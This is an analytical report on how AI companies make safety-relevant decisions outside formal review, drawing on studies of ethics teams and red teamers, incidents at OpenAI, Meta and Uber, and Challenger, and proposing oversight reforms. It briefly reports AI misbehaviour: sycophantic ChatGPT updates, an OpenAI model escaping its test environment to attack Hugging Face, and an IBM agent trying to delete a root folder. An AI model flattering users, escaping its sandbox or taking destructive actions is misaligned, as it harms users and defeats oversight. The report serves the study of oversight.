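Ali and colleagues explain these findings with the sociological idea of decoupling, which has two forms. In the first, a company adopts a policy but does little to carry it out. The electricity company would be doing this if it promised to review every product and never did. In the second, a company carries out the policy, but this has little effect on the result the policy was meant to achieve. The electricity company would be doing this if it hired a specialist, held the review, filed the report and still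 launched the assistant without the missing category.

Ali and colleagues expected the second form to be common in AI ethics, because the results are hard to measure and the demand for fairness comes largely from outside the core business. Their interviews fit this. The specialists did real work and sometimes got products changed, so the researchers reject the simpler charge of "ethics washing", that such teams exist only for show. But the results varied between product teams.

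Ethics work and product work can be quite separate. Siva, a director and one of the four interviewees outside ethics, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He thought that a small team couldn't audit every product, that each product team had its own standards and launch metrics, and that ethical problems rarely arose at a well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

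Six replies from acquaintances are only anecdotal evidence, and Siva was right that a small team can't check everything. But an outsider can learn little from the existence of an ethics team if the people who control products don't know about it.

### What practitioners said would help

When Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in 2019, much responsible AI work was barely organized. Eleven of the practitioners did it in addition to their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Most said their companies acted only under pressure from the press, the law or the public. Some raised the prospect of an exposé by ProPublica, an investigative news organization, to get managers' attention.

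The researchers asked what an ideal organization would look like. Most interviewees imagined a required review and report before the release of any new feature. They also wanted product teams' performance targets to include responsible AI, so that product managers would have a reason to spend time on it, and performance reviews to credit this work. One suggested having someone keep checking a system after its release. A few interviewees already had some of these arrangements, including internal review boards and ways to escalate concerns to management.

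Several groups of workshop participants went further, saying that a company should first ask whether it ought to build an AI system at all, and that work must stop if the answer is no. They recommended a veto at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. Nobody could overrule this veto for other reasons.

### From favors to a release process

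Some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied in 2023 had built much of what those practitioners wanted. Their programs typically began informally, with ethics staff looking for a product team with the time and interest to work with them. The ethics staff favored problems that were easy to fix or affected many users, because a visible success made it easier to get more staff.

A team might develop a fairness metric for one product, test it there and then turn it into a tool for others. In the most advanced programs, engineers built such metrics into the company's A/B testing platform, where product teams saw them next to the business results. Review procedures were optional at first, and one interviewee recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. They later became mandatory with support from the company's leaders.

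Seven of the 26 interviewees described an established release process. Product teams submitted risk assessments and test results, and specific people had to approve each stage. Senior leaders sometimes questioned whether a team had picked only favorable data. At one company, the ethics review was another step alongside the privacy, security and accessibility reviews.

Even so, the product team usually had the last word. An applied scientist at a company with such a process was asked to help reduce the risks of a major product three months before its release. The scientist summarized the instruction as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." A product team can measure a harm with little effort, but fixing it may delay a launch or remove a feature. An engineer whose team had added a fairness metric to the A/B testing platform said that "getting it included is one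 thing, having people take action on it is another."

Not all ethics staff want the veto that the workshop recommended. Nine of the interviewees saw their main contribution as giving product teams accurate information, and did not think they had the background to make the final decision. The applied scientist was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should decide because a model also has to be useful and affordable. The workshop participants were a self-selected group designing rules for an imaginary company, while some of the ethics staff may have lowered their expectations to match the power they had.

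Ahlawat and colleagues also found that many interviewees knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. The study is therefore stronger evidence about ethics staff's lack of authority than about how often their advice changes a product.

### Arguments that work, and the harms they leave out

Ethics staff can rarely give orders, so they have to persuade product teams. Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that worked: the law may require the change, the change would improve the product, and the company is already in a crisis.

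Legal arguments were the most effective. Thirteen interviewees took guidance from legal and policy staff or set their priorities by regulatory risk. One said that a single lawyer who says a regulation requires something can override any amount of disagreement among executives. Existing or expected laws had led some companies to set up whole teams to document their models or make ad delivery fairer.

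Ethics staff can avoid a debate over values by arguing from product quality. Kate, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Other interviewees pointed out that customers would be less likely to use a language model that made things up or produced abusive text. A client's demand can help in the same way, as it did for one of IBM's agent developers on personal data.

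A scandal or an election can give ethics staff unusual freedom to act, at least for a while. During one such period, an engineer developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, and the work later grew into a broader project.

The ethics specialist at the electricity company could try all three. If a regulator required utilities to protect customers on life support, the specialist could take the problem to the legal department. Without such a rule, the specialist could argue that sending these customers to the wrong place makes the assistant worse. But few customers depend on medical equipment, so the fix would hardly affect the average score. A crisis would probably persuade the product manager, but only after somebody had been hurt.

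Ahlawat and colleagues found gaps of this kind. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix made if there was no legal risk and the fix clearly hurt the product's results. Work that would help a small group was also hard to justify. One engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team resisted because such content was too small a part of the platform to affect the main goals. At other companies, a shift toward legal compliance left less time to explain models' decisions to users or give users more control.

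These arguments can also lead to the wrong fix. A company can avoid embarrassing replies about a minority by blocking words for that group, but then the product can't discuss the group at all. The researchers call the overall result "minimum viable ethics", a play on "minimum viable product", the simplest version a company can release.

Ali and colleagues are more positive about the language of product quality, because it helps ethics staff make their work part of the company's main business. The two views are compatible, because Kate's approach may be the best way to get a particular problem fixed, but a company that accepts no other argument will miss problems that don't affect sales.

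### Reviews that changed a product

Some reviews did change products. Before the release of one generative AI product, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature it considered exciting and easy to sell, but accepted the stricter recommendations for other parts of the system. At companies with an established process, reviewers could require essential changes before release and schedule less urgent ones for later versions.

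Even volunteers had some influence. Rakova and colleagues describe several companies where employees investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed, sometimes at risk to their careers. The employees' findings led the companies to set up full-time teams.

Reviews seem to work better when they come early. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they could shape a product's direction if they saw it during the design phase. A few worked at companies where every product team had to complete an impact assessment at the start. If the assessment classified the product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to approve it. Interviewees usually liked this arrangement because it caught problems that people without training would have missed. They said a checklist might not change anything by itself, but it could alert an expert who would then talk to the team.

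These are participants' own accounts of unnamed products, so outsiders cannot check how much the changes improved safety. Not acting on every concern can also be reasonable. Some of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought companies could not fix every potential problem before a release and needed to learn how people actually use a product. One agreed with their company's decision to market a new technology as experimental. But others said that people inside the company had known before a launch about problems that later dominated the news, and that nobody had made fixing them a priority.

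Deng and colleagues found across their 161 studies that the work has also become more professional. Some companies now have staff who train their colleagues in responsible AI. Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio held workshops with 21 people in industry who do this teaching for *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (2025), and found that much of the learning happens between colleagues on the job.

Professional status has not brought job security. Several companies dissolved or sharply cut their AI ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026). Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs shortly before the study or after their interviews. Some roles have firmer legal support, so a company can't simply abolish them in a reorganization. For example, according to *Building and Governing AI Systems*,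 England's National Health Service requires both the makers of health software and the organizations that deploy it to appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior, registered clinician who is accountable for the system's safety documentation.

### Red teamers and laboratory staff

More recent research suggests that companies have added testing without necessarily giving the testers more authority. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. The interviewees included company employees, contractors, university researchers and product managers. Eleven said red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes began just before public release.

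Managers often wanted the product to pass. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the engineers defending the system win. Another was on a team that found a way to pause the sensors supplying an AI weather prediction system. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and the organization's leaders angrily ordered the attacks to stop. In a government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted entirely of part-time interns.

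This closely resembles the late consultations that Ali and colleagues described, except in the role of regulation. American ethics staff used the law to get more done, whereas some Chinese companies saw no need to do more than it required. A domain expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the "second least compliant" in AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender and the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. These accounts suggest that a rule can strengthen a reviewer's position on the harms it covers but leave the reviewer little support on other harms.

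The participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had less than a year of experience in red teaming. Five were university researchers. The study shows that a newer kind of reviewer can face the same pressures as earlier reviewers, but with this sample it doesn't show how large American companies have changed since 2023.

Red teamers also have reasons to keep quiet. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares their work with other psychologically demanding jobs. It identifies insecure contracts and a lack of open discussion, possibly because of nondisclosure agreements, as obstacles to protecting red teamers' mental health. Most companies in the study by Ren and colleagues offered their red teamers no formal psychological support, even when the job involved looking at violent or pornographic material. Managers at one company gradually moved women into testing for pornography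 because they thought women were less likely to quit.

There is much less independent research on safety staff at the leading AI companies. Szymanski and colleagues observed a development team from the inside, but at a university. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column from March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. That estimate depends on who counts as a safety worker, and Anthropic has since moved some of its technical staff to alignment work. A larger staff can run more tests, but headcount doesn't show whether anyone has to act on the results.

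At OpenAI, employees who doubted the sycophantic ChatGPT update or warned about monitoring could raise concerns but could not stop the work. Poor test results did later stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's framework lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Any employee can also report a suspected violation, which OpenAI promises to investigate. But Stelling and colleagues gave the framework only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because it guaranteed neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation.

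## What the cases share and where they differ

Ethics staff, testers and safety specialists can object to a decision only if they hear about it. The table compares twelve decisions from the cases. "None reported" means no source mentions a review or objection, so there may still have been one.

| Decision | Record | Made by | Formal review | Objections | Time until it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
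| CarCorp: treat a credit score above 500 as a good lead | Training labels | Business analysts and a data scientist | None reported | Only about the data | Project stopped after about two months |
| Hospital algorithm: predict cost | Training label | Manufacturer's staff, not named | Unknown | Unknown | Fix still planned when the study appeared |
| Uber: no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk | Software | Engineers, not named | None reported | None reported | Nine months, with road tests stopped |
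| Uber: one-second braking pause | Software, and an email about a related change | Apparently a few engineers | None reported | Mostly after the collision | Nine months, with road tests stopped |
| Uber: one operator per car | Operating procedures | Managers, not named | None reported | Some staff | Nine months, with road tests stopped |
| IBM: sales agent never combines its database with web search | Permission setting | Developers | Unknown | None reported | No change reported |
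| OpenAI: release the April 2025 ChatGPT update | Test results and chat messages | Not named | Yes, and it passed the safety tests | Some testers | Rollback began within four days |
| OpenAI: test GPT-4o in one week | Launch schedule | Company leaders | Reviewers had to work within it | Some safety staff | Never |
| OpenAI: continue tests in 2026 without more monitoring | Emails | Senior executives | None reported | Two employees | Months, after the Hugging Face break-in |
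| Meta: allow romantic chat with children | Rulebook of more than 200 pages | Authors not named | Yes, several departments approved it | None reported | Weeks, after questions from Reuters |
| Meta: no parental control to turn chatbots off | Emails and messages | Generative AI leaders, citing Zuckerberg | Unknown | Employees who had pushed for the control | Almost two years |
| Unnamed companies: launch against ethics staff's advice | Mostly unknown | Product teams | Yes, often late | Ethics staff | Unknown |

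Evidence of most of these decisions is in working material, such as a label, a piece of software or a chat message. Meta's rulebook is the clear exception. Someone who read only the documents prepared for reviewers would have missed most of the other decisions.

People objected beforehand to staffing, test schedules, monitoring, launches and missing controls, but no source reports that anyone objected to a label or a list of categories on safety grounds. An employee can see at once that a car carries one person instead of two, but seeing the problem with a cutoff of 500 requires asking who falls just below it. The data scientist who gave up the celiac disease model did find a flaw of this kind without a reviewer's help.

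Executives mostly decided on dates and launches, while product teams decided on labels, categories and permissions. Uber's braking pause shows that the junior decisions were not necessarily less important. Execut decisions can also be divided among several people. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report on the ignored emails, reports that employees attributed many daily security decisions to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. They said Sam Altman was not deeply involved.

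Changes were often quick once somebody with authority wanted them. OpenAI restored an older version of ChatGPT in about a day, and the hospital algorithm's manufacturer could test a new label on data it already had. Companies took longer to notice or admit the problem, and usually did so only after outside pressure, such as a death, users' complaints, a research team's work or a reporter's questions. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay are exceptions, because both companies acted on their own assessments. CarCorp also stopped without outside pressure, but only because its model didn't work.

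### Four ways a risk got through

At CarCorp, nobody seems to have noticed a safety question. The same may be true of the hospital algorithm, though outsiders don't know what the manufacturer's staff considered. Uber's missing pedestrian goal is less clear, because the company's trainers knew about jaywalkers. Attention and the division of labor can explain these cases without any bad motive. According to an earlier paper that Barocas worked on, which Passi and Barocas quote, teams make many such decisions "early and quickly", before they know whether a project will succeed, and rarely reconsider them critically. By the time a project looks important enough to review, other work already depends on those decisions.

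New technology makes this worse. Nine of the 35 IBM developers told Lee and colleagues that AI agents were too new for organizations to have established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities. These developers relied on their own judgment about which harms mattered.

Some people recognize a risk but have no measure of it that counts in the decision. Ethics staff described this problem at companies that reward user engagement, and according to OpenAI's post-mortem, it also explains the ChatGPT update. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but had no sycophancy score for this version to set against the favorable A/B test. If objectors have to prove a risk with numbers, a company will mostly act on harms that somebody has already learned to measure.

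Two OpenAI employees asked for more monitoring, and Meta employees wanted parental controls. In both cases, people with more authority heard a specific request and refused it. At OpenAI they put the release date first, while the messages from Meta don't include a reason. Better numbers would probably not have helped these employees, because the explanation involves who holds authority and what the company rewards them for.

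It can be hard to tell whether a company had no way to measure a problem or overruled the people who noticed it. OpenAI says ChatGPT's testers lacked a measure of sycophancy, but its employees say the testers had already identified it and somebody overruled them.

Finally, reviewers may approve the risk themselves, as they did with Meta's rulebook. They may do so because they share a bad standard, depend on information from the people they are reviewing, or are recording an executive's decision. The signatures would look the same in each case. The ChatGPT update also passed a formal review, since the safety tests that could have blocked its release found nothing wrong.

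IBM's sales agent doesn't belong in any of these groups, and it shows that a decision made outside formal review can be a good one. A developer saw that confidential data could leak, and the team used a permission to prevent it.

### The Challenger comparison

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket through a joint sealed by rubber O-rings. A presidential commission criticized the managers' decisions, and news stories focused on the idea that managers had broken the rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake but not misconduct. She had expected to find violations, but she told Times Higher Education that the actions in question were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

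O-ring damage had appeared on earlier flights. Engineers officially recorded it as a possible danger, studied it, officially accepted the risk and flew again. When more damage appeared, they compared it with what they had accepted the last time. To use invented numbers, suppose the design allows no erosion and a ring comes back with 1 millimeter worn away. Tests suggest that the seal would hold even with 3 millimeters gone, so the engineers accept 1. A ring from a later flight has lost 1.4 millimeters, which is only a little more than 1 and still well below 3, so they accept that too. After several rounds they are accepting 2.5, although nobody proposed going from 0 to 2.5. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

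Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* explains why the damage did not alarm people more. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with less or none. Others were weak, because they came from unusual conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Others became so frequent that they looked like normal operation. NASA did stop flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but its schedule and budget left little time or money to study ambiguous problems thoroughly.

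Nobody hid the damage, and before each launch NASA reviewers challenged the engineers' risk assessments in a four-level Flight Readiness Review. But the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information, so each approval became part of the basis for the next one. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy," meaning that an organization's structure can obscure how serious a problem is even when everybody knows it exists. Following the rules also reassured people that they had done everything possible for safety.

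The Challenger accident followed years of approvals, but it involved a late warning too. Engineers were worried about the cold before the final launch but didn't have enough data to persuade managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

In 2003, foam debris destroyed a second shuttle, Columbia. Over the years, NASA had come to accept foam strikes as well. The investigators compared the organizational causes of the two accidents and found few differences. Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff, so its findings are not fully independent support for her theory.

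Of the AI cases, the ChatGPT update is the closest match to NASA's. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, much as NASA's engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted. If each update flatters users slightly more than the last, each test measures only that small increase. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and Altman admitted that more than one had been too sycophantic. But OpenAI hasn't published sycophancy scores for the whole series, so gradual drift is only an inference.

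OpenAI also received weak signals. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and OpenAI was not yet checking conversations for signs of distress.

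Uber partly fits this pattern. Supervisors repeatedly caught operators using their phones and treated each case as one person's failing, while the cars kept completing their routes. Unlike NASA, which had an elaborate procedure for accepting risks, Uber's unit had no formal safety plan, so its staff could get used to a danger without anyone officially accepting it.

A developer at IBM reasoned similarly, though with no known harm, and ranked a type of error low because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", especially with larger models. The developer may well be right, and it would be wasteful to keep worrying about a solved problem. But NASA's engineers also had a record of success, and it made them too confident.

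The comparison with Vaughan's engineers doesn't fit CarCorp or the hospital algorithm. Those engineers saw damage and explained it away, but accuracy tests on the hospital algorithm would not have revealed the bias, and CarCorp's model never came into use.

Meta's decisions about teenagers and romantic chatbots fit Vaughan's account worst. Employees clearly objected around the time of the release, before a long run of apparently safe use could have reassured them. This looks more like a knowing choice by senior people, though Meta disputes the state's account and the evidence is incomplete. Three of the main witnesses, Ravi Sinha, Antigone Davis and Nick Clegg, did not respond to requests for comment, according to Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters report. The rulebook may be closer to Vaughan's account, if each department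 approved it in good faith and trusted the others to have checked the details.

### Objections to the evidence

Many of these cases became public because something went wrong, which can make formal review look more useful than it is. Suppose a company reviews 100 of its 1,000 safety-relevant decisions, and 1% go badly wrong whether or not they were reviewed. Nine of the ten failures will come from unreviewed decisions, even though the reviews made no difference. To learn whether review helps, a researcher would also need to know about the 990 decisions that went well.

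No accident prompted the studies of CarCorp and IBM, so these cases show that people make safety-relevant decisions informally in ordinary projects too. But neither study used a representative sample, so neither provides an estimate of how often this typically happens.

Hindsight is another difficulty, because a danger that seems obvious after an accident may have been one of hundreds of possibilities beforehand. The NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years of crash records for the stretch of road where Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg. But a brick pattern on the median looked like a path, and the city had put up four signs there telling people not to cross.

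The best answer to this objection is warnings written before the harm, such as Meta's emails and the messages to OpenAI's executives. OpenAI's staff had also debated emotional dependence on chatbots in 2020 and 2021, when Replika, an app for creating AI companions, was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." But reporters and lawyers look for warnings that came true. Nobody has published the warnings that executives ignored without any bad result, so we can't say how often an executive should have believed a warning.

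Some sources also have grievances. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the fall of 2026, acknowledged that "various versions of events" were circulating. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded to their letter with an internal memo and a public statement. But a grievance doesn't always make an account one-sided. Korbak and colleagues also wrote that, until their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which is more favorable to OpenAI than some other insiders' accounts.

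The main findings don't depend on anonymous employees or one side's claims in a lawsuit. The NTSB had the car's data, Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' records, and OpenAI admitted that it had put users' reactions ahead of its testers' doubts. The evidence on motives and on who made the final decision is weaker, because it often comes from those anonymous or one-sided sources.

The hardest objection to answer is that formal rules may shape daily choices without leaving a visible trace. The rule separating the IBM sales agent's two tools depended on whether the company had approved Google Search to receive confidential data. That approval may have come from a formal process, even if the developer applied the rule alone. Regulation also influenced how some IBM developers ranked risks, and Lee and colleagues describe European data protection and AI laws as important catalysts. At IBM, a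 cybersecurity team also caught an agent trying to find and delete a root folder, the top-level folder that contains a computer's other files.

Formal rules and reviewers therefore probably influence more decisions than the table suggests. But their influence isn't always protective. The credit reporting law that protected applicants' privacy also left CarCorp's team with only rough score ranges on which to base its cutoff of 500.

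### How much is settled outside formal review?

No published study appears to have measured what share of an AI product's safety-relevant behavior is decided outside formal review. Existing figures measure other things. Deng and colleagues counted papers, and Lee and colleagues counted developers who mentioned a practice or an obstacle. Yao and colleagues did calculate a share, but it was the share of tool and application pairs without enforced human approval. Those pairs are easier to count than decisions because they are easy to define and their settings are visible in the code, while a decision is harder to define and the code doesn't show who discussed it.

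Researchers who wanted a real count would need access to several companies, including ones without a known accident. They would need to collect changes to labels, prompts, permissions, reward signals, launch criteria and schedules, along with the messages that explain them. To avoid hindsight bias, people who didn't know how the products had turned out would judge which changes were safety-relevant. For each of these, the researchers would need to find out whether a reviewer saw the choice itself or only its results, whether there was still time to change it, and whether any formal rule had already limited the options.

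Even then, the answer would depend on what the researchers counted. Suppose the electricity company made 40 safety-relevant changes to its assistant in a year, and reviewers saw 10 of them. By number, 75% of the safety-relevant decisions were made outside review. But the researchers could also undo each change in a test copy and measure how many harmful replies it had caused or prevented. If the 10 reviewed changes accounted for 60% of those replies, 40% of the effect came from outside review. Both figures would be correct, and a company and its critics would probably quote different ones.

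Obermeyer and colleagues isolated one decision in this way by changing only the algorithm's label. The method's results are harder to interpret when decisions interact, as they did at Uber. Leaving the Volvo's own automatic braking on might have saved Herzberg, and so might a second operator who was watching the road. Because undoing either decision could have prevented the whole harm, the method would assign each 100% of the responsibility. It could assign almost none to the one-second pause, since removing that alone might not have saved her. The shares would add up to far more than 100%, so the researchers would need a rule for dividing responsibility before they could say how much of it came from decisions made outside review.

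## What this implies for the design of oversight

Risks got through in these cases because nobody noticed them, because the people who noticed had no metric that carried weight in the decision, because somebody with authority refused to act, or because the reviewers approved them. No single reform deals with all four. The table lists seven proposals and the situations where each would help most. Much of the evidence comes from aviation, medicine, banking and nuclear power, because few AI companies have tried these proposals in a way that outsiders could study.

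| Proposal | Helps most when | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review triggered by specified changes | Nobody has noticed a safety question | Teams learn to avoid the trigger |
| Criteria fixed before the results | A known risk has no weight against good test scores | The criteria leave out the harm, or somebody waives them |
| Veto for named reviewers | Somebody with authority refuses a request | Executives choose reviewers who won't use it |
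| Written records of decisions and dissent | A warning gets lost or somebody overrules it | People stop writing things down |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | Reviewers approve a bad standard | Management influences the auditors |
| Protected whistleblowing | Somebody with authority refuses a request | The protection covers too few people or harms |
| Outside evaluators in the company | Insiders miss a problem or have grown used to it | The evaluators depend on the company's goodwill |

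### Reviewing changes instead of launches

A launch review comes late and covers hundreds of earlier choices at once. A company could instead list the kinds of change that always go to a reviewer, whenever they happen. The list might include new prediction targets or sets of categories, new reward signals or weights, wider tool permissions, and new groups of users. A company that licenses its model from a supplier could add the supplier's updates to the list.

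With such a list, a reviewer would have seen CarCorp's credit score cutoff while Alex was still preparing the labels, and OpenAI's reviewers would have heard about the thumbs-up signal before engineers trained ChatGPT on it. The reviewers could have asked who had credit scores just below 500, or what kind of answer users tend to like, as soon as someone proposed the change, without waiting for a finished model.

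Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act contains a rule of this type. The provider of a high-risk system must repeat the official compliance check after a "substantial modification". This is roughly a change that the original check did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

A safety review can become outdated when a later design change doesn't reopen it, as happened with Boeing's 737 MAX. The airliner had software that could push its nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Gates (2019), in the Seattle Times' *Flawed analysis, failed oversight*, reported that Boeing's safety analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration listed the limit for each movement as 0.6 degrees. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, but the analysis kept the old figure. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. It had other serious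 faults, including its reliance on a single sensor, so a second review might not have prevented the crashes.

Triggers are less effective against omissions. Uber's engineers had never written a rule about jaywalkers, so there was no rule whose removal could trigger a review. A trigger for new lists of categories or goals would have sent the list to a reviewer, but the reviewer would still have had to notice what was missing.

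An invented example shows how much a trigger could help. A company makes 300 product changes a week, 6 of them safety-relevant, and its reviewers have time to read 15. If they choose at random, they read 5% of the changes and catch 0.3 of the 6 on average. The company then introduces a trigger that flags 30 changes a week, including 5 of the 6. The reviewers can read half of the flagged changes, so they catch 2.5 on average, more than eight times as many for the same work.

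But a review takes a few days, and teams learn to avoid it. One engineer finds that nobody questions a change labeled "configuration cleanup". Another raises a reward weight in five steps, each too small to set off the trigger. After six months, the trigger flags only 12 changes a week, including 1 of the 6.

| | Random reading | Trigger works | Teams avoid the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes flagged per week | None | 30 | 12 |
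| Safety-relevant changes among them | None | 5 | 1 |
| Share of flagged changes that reviewers read | Not applicable | 50% | 100% |
| Safety-relevant changes that reviewers read | 0.3 | 2.5 | About 1 |

Reviewers now catch less than half as many of the changes that matter, even though the share of flagged changes they read has risen from 50% to 100%. A manager who tracks that share would wrongly conclude that oversight had improved. Reviewers could use their three spare readings to check unflagged changes at random, but they would find an important one only about once every 19 weeks.

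A better defense is to have software detect changes in the code and settings, regardless of what the team calls them. It should compare each reward weight with the last value a reviewer approved, not with last week's value, so that it flags a large change even when the team makes it in five small steps. This would also guard against the gradual drift that Vaughan found at NASA. After every incident, the company could check whether the software had flagged the change responsible.

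An AI model could also read all 300 changes and pick out the most worrying for human reviewers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a similar system for finding research that an international agreement has banned. It points out that inspectors would have to verify that the screening happens every time, and that the model hasn't been tricked and isn't sabotaging the work. A company would have the same problems, although it could at least give the model the actual changes. Meta's automated reviews rely instead on a product team's answers to a questionnaire.

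In this example, catching a change only means that a reviewer reads it. If reviewers recognize the danger half the time and product teams act on half of their objections, the trigger at its best prevents about 0.6 of the 2.5 harmful changes it catches each week.

### Criteria fixed before the results

Before the A/B test of the April 2025 ChatGPT update, OpenAI could have set a rule for weighing its testers' doubts against good user ratings. For instance, it might have decided to hold the release if two of six testers thought the tone had become worse, whatever the users' ratings. Similarly, a stopping rule ends a trial once reports of a particular harm pass a set number. Both rules make it harder to dismiss a test as unimportant after seeing an inconvenient result.

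The best evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did, after researchers had begun to register that measure in advance. Medicine changed in other ways too, but the difference suggests that people who can choose a measure after seeing the results tend to find a favorable one.

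Stelling and colleagues recommend that frontier AI companies pair a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard of protection. A company whose model shows that sign would have to meet the standard or pause. All twelve frameworks they studied scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Some had also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. Setting criteria in advance is therefore of limited use unless the company also publishes any changes to them.

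People can set criteria only for harms they have thought of. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, so it could not have set a limit on a sycophancy score. It could only have made a rule about when testers' objections block a release, and such a rule would sometimes block a good model because a few testers dislike its style. A company may reasonably want to allow exceptions, but someone should have to sign each one and give a reason.

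### Vetoes and written dissent

A veto lets a named reviewer stop a release until somebody resolves the problem. It would have mattered most where people with authority refused a specific request, as they did with parental controls at Meta. There is little direct evidence on how well vetoes work at AI companies, since few have anyone in a position to hold one. Stelling and colleagues also scored the frameworks on whether they include an executive dedicated to risk. The median score was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar role in detail.

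OpenAI's concern about a "filibuster" is fair. A reviewer can be wrong, and doesn't have to answer to customers or investors for a delay. A company could limit the veto to two weeks, after which the board would have to decide in writing. Two extra weeks would have tripled the one-week testing period for GPT-4o.

How effective a veto is also depends on who appoints the reviewer and who can dismiss them. OpenAI's leadership, for example, appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group. A veto doesn't help if the reviewer sees nothing wrong, as at Meta, where the chief ethicist was among the staff who approved the chatbot rules.

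Even without a veto, a reviewer can put an objection on record. One page is enough for a useful record of what the company decided, who decided it and on what evidence, who disagreed, and what would make the company reconsider. Such a record could have shown whether the warning about ChatGPT's flattery was vague, as OpenAI says, or specific, as its employees remember. It would also make executives think about how their reasons will look later.

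*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that decision-makers should show that they understand what they are approving. The decision-maker signs a statement that their understanding is sufficient, backed by evidence that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. The paper's template has a section for "felt unease", which can point to a flaw that nobody has identified yet. A similar section for testers would have given those who thought the ChatGPT update felt off a place to record their concern.

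The researchers tried the method on two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Filling in the documents led them to change the decision and the system's design, as well as the safety argument. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not tried them on anyone, so it is unclear whether a busy executive would take the exercise seriously.

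Records have limits as a safeguard. Barrett and colleagues themselves warn that a well-written safety document no longer shows that its writers understood the system when they work in a hurry or have AI write it. NASA kept flying the shuttle even though its engineers had carefully documented the O-ring damage. Companies may also avoid creating records that could hurt them in court, since New Mexico used Meta's internal messages against it. If so, a rule requiring written reasons may move the real discussion into phone calls.

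### Internal audit and whistleblowing

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team that checks whether a company's risk management works. The team would be independent of senior management and report to the board of directors. Most listed companies already use a version of this arrangement, known as the Three Lines Model. In the electricity company, the product team would be the first line, responsible for the assistant and its risks. The ethics specialist would be in the second line, which advises and challenges the first, and internal audit would be the third.

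An auditor at the electricity company would assess whether the board can rely on the company's ethics reviews, not whether the assistant is safe. The auditor might discover that the ethics specialist usually sees a product only two weeks before launch, and tell the board that it should not rely on the reviews. Non-executive board members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Schuett describes a similar division of labor, in which the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are and the chief auditor reports how far the board can trust those figures.

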